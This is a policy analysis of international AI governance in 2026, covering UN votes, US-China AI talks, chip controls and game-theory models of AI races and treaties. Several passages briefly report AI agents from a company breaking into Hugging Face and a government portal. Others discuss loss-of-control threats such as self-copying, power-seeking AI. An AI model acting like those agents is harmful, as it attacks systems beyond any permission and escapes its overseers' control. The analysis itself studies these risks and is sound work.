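Slow ratification does not prove that governments have lost interest. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold for entry into force, took more than two and a half years to reach it, and the United States joined later. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, summarises the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's account of the current delay. A government improves its reputation as soon as it signs, but ratifying can require a vote in parliament and new laws. Entry into force would also create a conference of the parties that could interpret the treaty and monitor how governments carry it out,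 which some may prefer to put off. Signing still has some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

### The United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities and risks, but they cannot make rules. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (UN, 2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

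The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, AP (2026) reports. She also complained that the selection of members lacked transparency. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The objection about ceding authority seems exaggerated for a panel that only summarises research, unless one expects its advice to become standards that governments feel obliged to follow.

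American opposition predated that vote. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The next day, the General Assembly held an opening session of the Global Dialogue, where delegates discussed social, economic and scientific questions but not military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

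UN members were much more divided in late November 2026, when Russia proposed a resolution on AI in the Assembly's economic committee. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) that the draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. European governments had voted for the panel in February, so they probably objected to the draft's wording or to Russia's sponsorship.

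The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said that governments backed the draft because they wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026) reports that the sponsors wanted developing countries to have more access to AI. The 79 votes were not votes to slow AI down, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

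China makes a similar appeal. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries share technology and coordinate their rules. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that in October 2026 China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Mills also cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance.

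Those countries have good reason to welcome an organisation that would include them. China would also gain influence over standards and new users for its companies' models. Its proposals are mainly about sharing AI, and a government can promote them without accepting limits on its own developers.

### Red lines and the Security Council

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, and to enforce the ban. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission.

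With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on such a list. The EU has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, within its own territory, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves bans to each government. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, have since joined the UN's scientific panel, which can describe the dangers but has no power to ban anything.

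The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, though the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

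Amodei recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and misuse, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. The weapons ban would be the easiest of these to agree on because most countries have already renounced biological weapons under the 1972 convention. It would add to that convention only if it also required governments to control what AI companies release.

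The other speakers disagreed about the danger and the remedy. Altman called for international cooperation and said that companies could slow down on their own, as they had before. Bengio urged governments to make binding agreements instead of relying on companies, and told them that the race was "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Delangue was less alarmed, although OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He argued that the biggest risk was the gap between the few who have powerful AI and everyone else, and that fear was a bad basis for decisions. But he too wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

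Council members disagreed about how to respond, and a briefing does not require a vote. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. As long as that is American policy, the Council can probably discuss binding limits but not impose them. Trump's officials were also talking with China about a system for reporting serious AI incidents, so they do not oppose all cooperation.

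### The Miami summit

The leaders of the G20 will meet at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). They are due to consider the Carolina Principles, an American text on new technologies that G20 ministers endorsed in early September. The principles advise governments to write rules for each sector, avoid creating new regulators and work more closely with companies when assessing technology.

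InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) says that all 20 members, including China and Russia, supported the G20's AI principles. That count is doubtful because, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*, the United States had said it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting that year. Still, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, American and Chinese ministers agreed on an AI text that favours light regulation.

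Some participants wanted more. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed to the recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for international standards and oversight. If the leaders adopt the ministers' text unchanged, Andy Burnham will find it harder to get the stronger safeguards he wants from the G20 in 2027, because other members can say they have just agreed to avoid new regulators.

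### More signatures, weaker commitments

An agreement reached by consensus can require no more than the group's least willing member will accept. Each extra government may object to a different clause, and negotiators usually respond by deleting it or making it optional. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed that there was a danger, and ten of them could go further and discuss how to test for it. The Delhi declaration, which almost 90 governments and organisations signed, did not commit them to anything.

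Agreements among more governments tend to be weaker, but not always. The AI Act binds 27 countries because EU members have common courts and had already agreed to let a majority of them pass laws of this kind. The Council of Europe's convention shows that weakening a text doesn't guarantee wide participation either. For catastrophic risk, which governments sign also matters more than how many do. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were both among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States was not among the 117 that voted for the UN panel.

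Supporters of broad forums argue that everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, so the few countries that build frontier AI have no right to decide alone how much risk to take. If a government cannot afford its own experts, a panel that serves all UN members also helps it judge what the companies tell it. A country that had no say in the rules would have less reason to turn away developers trying to escape them.

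The first objection to these agreements is that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach a consensus, as the Stimson Center points out. The Council of Europe set up its first AI committee in 2019 and opened the convention for signature five years later. In that time, ChatGPT came out and changed what most people meant by AI.

A broad forum can also produce a treaty that the most important countries don't join. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* compares a future UN agreement on AI to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Most of the world's governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain, so they reasonably use these meetings to ask for more access to AI. A forum that gives them an equal voice will be fairer, but it will probably spend more time on access than on the risk of extinction.

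## What have the United States and China agreed, and what divides them?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By early December 2026 they had not agreed on any limit on training or releasing a model.

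### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an easy commitment to make, since neither government claimed to want machines that could launch missiles by themselves. The statement left out AI systems that might advise the person making the decision, for example by interpreting a radar signal as an attack. Neither side offered a way to verify the other's compliance.

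Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to support each other as hosts of that year's summits of the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The friendliness was mostly between the two leaders. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that two days before Trump landed, American prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal agent of China. The specific agreements on AI came four months after the summit.

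| Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Officials' talks, no joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Statement by Biden and Xi |
| Beijing, May 2026 | General framework for relations | Announcements by both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Two separate texts, almost identical |
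| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations; undefined guardrails | Remarks by Trump and his treasury secretary |

### One dialogue with two names

The new talks began as part of the trade negotiations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them. Both men are much more powerful than the officials who met in Geneva. But they also negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths (metals that industry needs and China mostly supplies), so either side could hold up the AI talks to win concessions on other issues.

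After the state visit, each government published its own text. The table uses the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
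| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology SI. The Chinese text still uses the term AI, but the difference matters little because SI is only the Trump administration's name for AI.

A more serious problem is that neither text defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government whose company built the agents would then have to convince the other that it had not ordered an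 attack. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI incident could need a much faster reply than the balloon did, because a swarm of AI agents can attack many computers within hours.

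Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out fairly detailed aims for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides first decide what counts as a serious risk and what model behaviour counts as severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The account also proposed bringing more countries into the discussion. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China while Washington moved slowly.

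This agenda is more ambitious than the September texts. Even if the governments never agreed on a limit, shared definitions would let officials compare incidents and notice when they were becoming more serious. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, wanted the governments to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th, but by early December there was no clear public report that it had happened. Officials could have met quietly or postponed it. Contact had not broken down altogether, however. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that China's commerce ministry announced a meeting of the two countries' working group on agriculture on 23 and 24 November.

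### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, but issued no joint text on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's version says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no agreed safety mechanism. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) noted that the White House had not published its own account that day.

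The more specific claims come from Trump and Bessent.

| Claim | Source | In China's account? |
|---|---|---|
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi | Yes |
| Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent, to CNBC on 20 November | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, to NBC | No |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump, to reporters | No |

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a large operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether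 a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

If China did agree, the agreement goes further than Biden's statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly confirmed the promise and could later deny having made it.

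The "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought they were good to have but "didn't get into the definition". Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit on training frontier models could easily reduce the value of American technology companies by that much.

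On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that AI had a few bad elements to manage carefully, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that might control or hold it back, Interfax-Ukraine reports. He can oppose a global regulator and still accept a deal with Xi alone, so the speech does not contradict his talk of guardrails. But he also objected to controlling the technology, which a binding limit would do whoever negotiated it.

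The same day, an American rule took effect restricting remote access to advanced chips, which lets Chinese companies use chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The Commerce Department had issued the rule three days earlier. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the Chinese account of the meeting left out chip controls. So the rule evidently did not stop either leader from presenting the summit as a success.

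### What the United States wants, and what limits it

Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". He said that keeping humans in command of military operations had nothing to do with that competition. Both countries lose if a machine starts a war by mistake, so it makes sense for them to cooperate on preventing that while competing on the rest. A limit on training, however, would hold back the models they are competing to build.

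He also claimed that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that American companies must stay at the frontier to defend against them. But the best-known AI attack of 2026, on Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own agents. Better American models may help stop Chinese hackers, but they don't protect anyone if an American company loses control of its AI.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump approves of the talks partly because he believes the United States is ahead. Chan is also quoted in The Straits Times as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right about Trump's reasons, a sudden Chinese advance could endanger even the talks, though it might also persuade Americans that they had less to lose by agreeing to limits on AI.

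Distrust of China is one of the few attitudes that Republicans and Democrats in Congress share. Congress has moved closer to passing the three chip bills in the defence bill, and a senator has proposed revoking China's normal trade status.

A president who negotiates with China therefore risks looking weak to both parties, and the midterm results do not guarantee China a friendlier negotiating partner in 2029.

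### What China wants, and what limits it

China's government wants to catch up with the United States in AI. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are about using AI throughout the economy and don't show that Chinese leaders are racing to build superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, does want to build AI with general human-level ability, and the government has celebrated his success.

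Chinese leaders have also acknowledged serious risks. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Xi told the party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. An official standards committee went further in its September 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans.

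Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that such concerns had spread from scientists to policymakers. Earlier that year Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, helped draw up red lines with Western colleagues, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. It is hard to tell how seriously China's leaders take this danger. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about loss of control, foreign hackers or criticism of the party.

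The Chinese Communist Party wants control, which gives it a reason to fear an AI system that nobody can command but also makes it reluctant to let foreigners inspect its data centres or learn what its military is doing with AI. Chinese officials also have different priorities. The internet regulator worries about what chatbots tell the public, while economic ministries and local governments want investment and growth. Voters cannot settle that dispute, and outsiders see little of it. If Xi decided to limit AI, though, he would not need the 67 Senate votes that a treaty can require in the United States.

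Chinese officials have rejected calls to slow AI development, suspecting that leading American companies want to stop the race while they are ahead. ChinaTechNews.com reports that China's leadership joined state media in criticising Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". The suspicion is understandable, because his proposal includes tighter chip limits for China and would preserve an American lead even if he is sincere about the danger.

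The main obstacle to binding limits is the question of which country would be ahead when they took effect. A common ceiling at the current American level would let Chinese developers catch up, ending the American lead. Freezing both countries at their current levels would make that lead permanent. Neither government has said publicly what compromise between these options it could accept.

### Would China ever stop?

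Brett Guthrie claims that China will not stop developing AI, and he is probably right that it would not stop on its own. China's plans depend on rapid growth in AI, its leaders see the technology as a source of national power, and because it is behind, it has little reason to slow down first.

The claim that China would never stop under any agreement is much weaker, because nobody has offered it one. The Trump administration opposes binding international limits, so China has not had to respond to a proposal that would restrain American companies equally. Xi has asked for shared AI rules and technical standards, most recently at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but he could support those without slowing anyone down, so his request doesn't show that he would accept a limit.

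China has stopped profitable technologies when its leaders thought them dangerous. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining, although it was then the world's largest mining centre. Most of the industry left within months, but hidden mining continued, and by early 2022 China again had about a fifth of the world's total, according to researchers at Cambridge University. The ban shows that the government can shut down an industry at short notice, but also that other countries could not rely on its word alone that every data centre had complied.

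Chinese officials saw cryptocurrency as a threat to their control of money, and it was much less important to China than AI, which they consider essential to the economy and the army. The party would probably accept a limit on AI only if it believed that advanced AI threatened its own survival, or that the Americans were giving up as much. China has also been slow to carry out the promises it has already made to Trump. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by bdnews24, said that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". An agreement on AI would work better if each side had to complete one step before the other took the next.

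### Do chip controls make a deal more likely?

Supporters say export controls help in three ways. The controls extend the United States' lead, which gives American companies more time to slow down safely. They give the United States something to offer in negotiations. As long as a few suppliers make most of the advanced chips, governments can also track where the chips go, which would help them check compliance with a limit on training.

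The chips matter to China. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Export controls have also served as a bargaining tool. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths. But the deal mostly returned both countries to where they had been a few weeks earlier, and it did not require either to limit its own AI.

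Critics reply that controls lead China to see safety as an excuse for holding it back. Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva in 2024. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence, because it was building its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Even so, an offer to sell more H200s is worth little to a government that doesn't want its companies to buy them. And if Chinese factories catch up, the United States will lose its leverage and an easy way to count China's chips.

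Remote access may give the United States more bargaining power. China's ministries protested against the November rule, which suggests that Chinese companies need foreign data centres. The United States could offer to relax the rule in return for incident reports or inspections.

The controls did not prevent the talks of September or November 2026, so the strongest form of the critics' argument is wrong. But there is no sign that the controls have made China more willing to accept a limit. They probably make it easier for the United States to agree to one, because a president with a secure lead has less to fear from a pause. They probably also make it harder for China to agree, because Xi would have to accept a limit from a government that is openly trying to keep him behind.

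Export controls on chips are most useful in a negotiation if the United States is prepared to relax them. At present the Commerce Department can do so with a new rule or licence. If Congress writes the controls into the defence bill, a future president who wants to trade chips for limits on Chinese AI training may first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

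## When would a state join a treaty and keep to it?

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI. Each would join a treaty and stay in it only if it expected to do better inside than outside. That expectation depends on how dangerous it thinks an AI race is, how much it thinks the winner would gain, and what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on others' choices, can show how these beliefs together affect a state's decision.

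### A race between two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally strong states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10. If either races, the winner gets 15 and the loser gets 0. A state that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. But any race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and then each state loses 85, even if it held back.

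| What a state does | What its rival does | Expected result | c = 2% | c = 10% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 15 − 100c | 13 | 5 | −5 |
| Holds back | Races | −85c | −1.7 | −8.5 | −17 |
| Races | Races | 7.5 − 92.5c | 5.65 | −1.75 | −11 |

At a 2% risk, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 13 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 5.65 instead of −1.7 if the rival races. So both race and get 5.65, although each would get 10 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone would not help, because each side would do better by breaking it.

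Above 5%, a lone racer expects less than 10, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival races, the state does better by racing as well, because the danger exists either way and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. This is an assurance game. Both states prefer joint restraint, but joint restraint and an all-out race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

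The 5% comes from comparing what a lone racer could gain with what it could lose. Winning is worth 5 more than joint restraint and catastrophe is 95 worse, so the two balance when the risk is 5 in 100. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has a similar calculation, in which the game changes at a risk of 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also argue that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes it an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

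Taking superintelligence seriously enough to fear it may also make a government want it more. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called a safety treaty "fanciful" for roughly this reason. If winning were worth 25 instead of 15, the risk would have to exceed about 14% before restraint could be the better choice. Frightening evidence about AI therefore helps a treaty only if it raises the perceived danger faster than the perceived value of winning.

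Above 5%, a state still has to decide how far to trust its rival. Holding back pays if the chance that the rival will do the same exceeds

7.5(1 − c) / [7.5(1 − c) + 100c − 5].

A state loses 7.5(1 − c) by holding back while its rival races, and gains 100c − 5 by holding back when its rival does too. The more both sides fear a race, the less confidence each needs that the other will hold back. At a risk (c) of 10%, a state needs to be about 57% confident, but at 20% it needs to be only about 29% confident.

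The political scientist James Fearon (1995) thought in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two states could solve a game like this by talking, if coordination were their only problem. But a state that secretly plans to race also benefits if its rival holds back, so it will make the same promises as an honest one, and its rival cannot rely on promises alone. Still, if Washington and Beijing both thought the risk was well above the level at which restraint is worthwhile, they would have good reason to look for ways to check on each other. There is little sign that they are doing so. Probably at least one of them thinks the danger is smaller or the gains from racing are larger.

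The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 10% risk and two racers, each cutting corners to stay ahead, create a 20% risk. Joining the race would then be worth −11 and holding back −8.5, so a state should hold back even if its rival raced. Advocates of stopping unilaterally need an argument of this kind.

### What would make restraint the better choice?

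The two governments need similar beliefs about the risk. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 2%, the less worried government will race, and the other, knowing this, will race too. Each must also know that the other shares its assessment, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, so the two countries do not meet this condition at present, whatever Xi believes. Shared incident reports could bring their beliefs closer.

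Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit. Most of this evidence dates from before Trump's second term, and he has since revoked Biden's order. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

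A state's willingness to pause depends as much on what the winner of a race would gain as on the danger. A government has less reason to race if it expects to live tolerably with a rival's victory. In Roussel and colleagues' main case, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the winner takes everything. Their formulas imply that equal rivals start to prefer a joint pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, that threshold falls to about 0.8 times.

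Nobody knows how large the winner's advantage would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that superintelligence could make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines or building an impenetrable missile shield. It also reports Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. If the sceptics are right, politicians who talk about winning the AI race exaggerate the prize and make a treaty needlessly harder to reach.

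Penalties can make restraint worthwhile even when states think the risk is low. At a perceived risk of 2%, a state that races alone in the example gets 13, compared with 10 for joint restraint, so a penalty above 3 makes racing alone the worse option and creates an assurance game. With a penalty just above 3, a state would still need to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back. A penalty of 5 lowers the required confidence to about 79%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 51%. If the treaty's members would catch only half of all cheats, they would have to double each penalty to get the same effect. They would also have to impose penalties early, because a state that had already won a decisive advantage could ignore them.

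Rewards can also make joint restraint stable. At 2%, they do so if trade, access to chips or other benefits raise its value above 13. Losing those benefits is then a penalty, and governments may find it easier to withhold them than to agree on sanctions.

Fast detection also helps by reducing a cheat's chance of winning. The example assumes that a state racing alone is certain to win, but a rival that discovers the cheating can start racing too. At a 2% risk, cheating stops being worthwhile once the cheat's chance of winning falls below about 80%. If that chance is 70%, an honest state would need to be about 68% confident that its rival will comply, and at 60% only about 34%. Inspectors need to catch serious violations before the cheat has a commanding lead, but they don't have to catch every violation immediately.

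Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar figure in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how rules built into AI chips could support a treaty. They assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Their treaty holds if a state that cheats has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to about 56%, so inspectors would have to catch cheating almost immediately. They treat defeat as no better than extinction, which they admit probably makes cheating look less tempting than it would be to a real government.

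Countries that deal with each other for decades can often cooperate without much trust, because each can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, since the first country to build AI with general human-level ability might end the contest. In their model, cooperation over time is easier if that moment is likely to be far off and if careful development is profitable in the meantime. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not deter either of them, because the victim could not retaliate.

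### Unequal rivals, shifting power and private companies

Rivals are rarely equal. Suppose the leading state has a 90% chance of winning an open race and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. It expects about 11.5 from racing, so it would refuse a treaty worth 10. The trailing state expects about −0.2 from racing, so it would badly want the treaty. If it could transfer concessions worth 2 to the leader, the leader would get 12 and the trailing state 8, and both would do better than by racing. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, the leader would prefer the treaty even without concessions.

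Roussel and colleagues find the opposite problem, a laggard reluctant to stop. When the odds are split 80–20, their formulas imply that the laggard holds back only if catastrophe is about 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, almost twice the figure for equal rivals. The results differ because restraint has different effects in the two models. In theirs, the leader keeps its lead during the pause and will probably still build superintelligence first, so the laggard has less to gain from stopping. In the example, a treaty cancels the lead and gives both sides 10. Whether the United States or China would be harder to persuade therefore depends on whether the treaty preserves the American lead.

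The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials can count missiles and aircraft much more easily than they can measure AI. If both governments think they have a 90% chance of winning, both may refuse the treaty, although at least one must be wrong. Fearon describes a similar mistake before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance. Japan could not easily correct the Russians without giving away its plans. An AI developer that proved how far ahead it was might likewise show a rival how to catch up.

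Even if the governments agree on all the facts, one may be unable to make a believable promise about the future. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will stop it from breaking the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to act now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong post, argues that this problem could lead a government to attack before its enemy builds superintelligence.

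AI makes the problem worse because the treaty would regulate a source of future power. Powell (2006) showed that much the same mechanism explains conflicts over issues that affect later bargaining strength, citing the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. If China accepted a limit that left it further behind every year, it would have less power to insist on fair treatment later. The United States would have the same worry about a limit that let China catch up. A treaty is more likely to last if it keeps the balance of power fairly steady, or if the parties regularly renegotiate its terms.

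The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but companies build frontier AI. A company's owners would collect much of the profit from winning the race, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the rest of the world, so a company can want to race even when its government would be better off with a treaty. Each government would need evidence that the other was enforcing the treaty's limits on its own companies. A company might also break a limit without telling its government, or lose control of AI agents that then broke one. The treaty would need a way to distinguish these cases from cheating by a government before the other side retaliated.

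### How many states does a treaty need?

Economists worked out much of the theory of treaty membership by studying pollution. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett started from the premise that no outside authority can enforce an environmental treaty. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the problem.

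Suppose that each country that cuts its pollution spends 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If four countries cut together, each receives a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5. If one left, the other three would receive only 3 each, less than their cost, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its net gain of 0.5. But if ten countries had joined and one left, the other nine would still benefit from continuing, so the country that left would save 3.5 and lose only 1. Countries would keep leaving until four remained, although each would have a net gain of 96.5 if 100 countries all cut their pollution.

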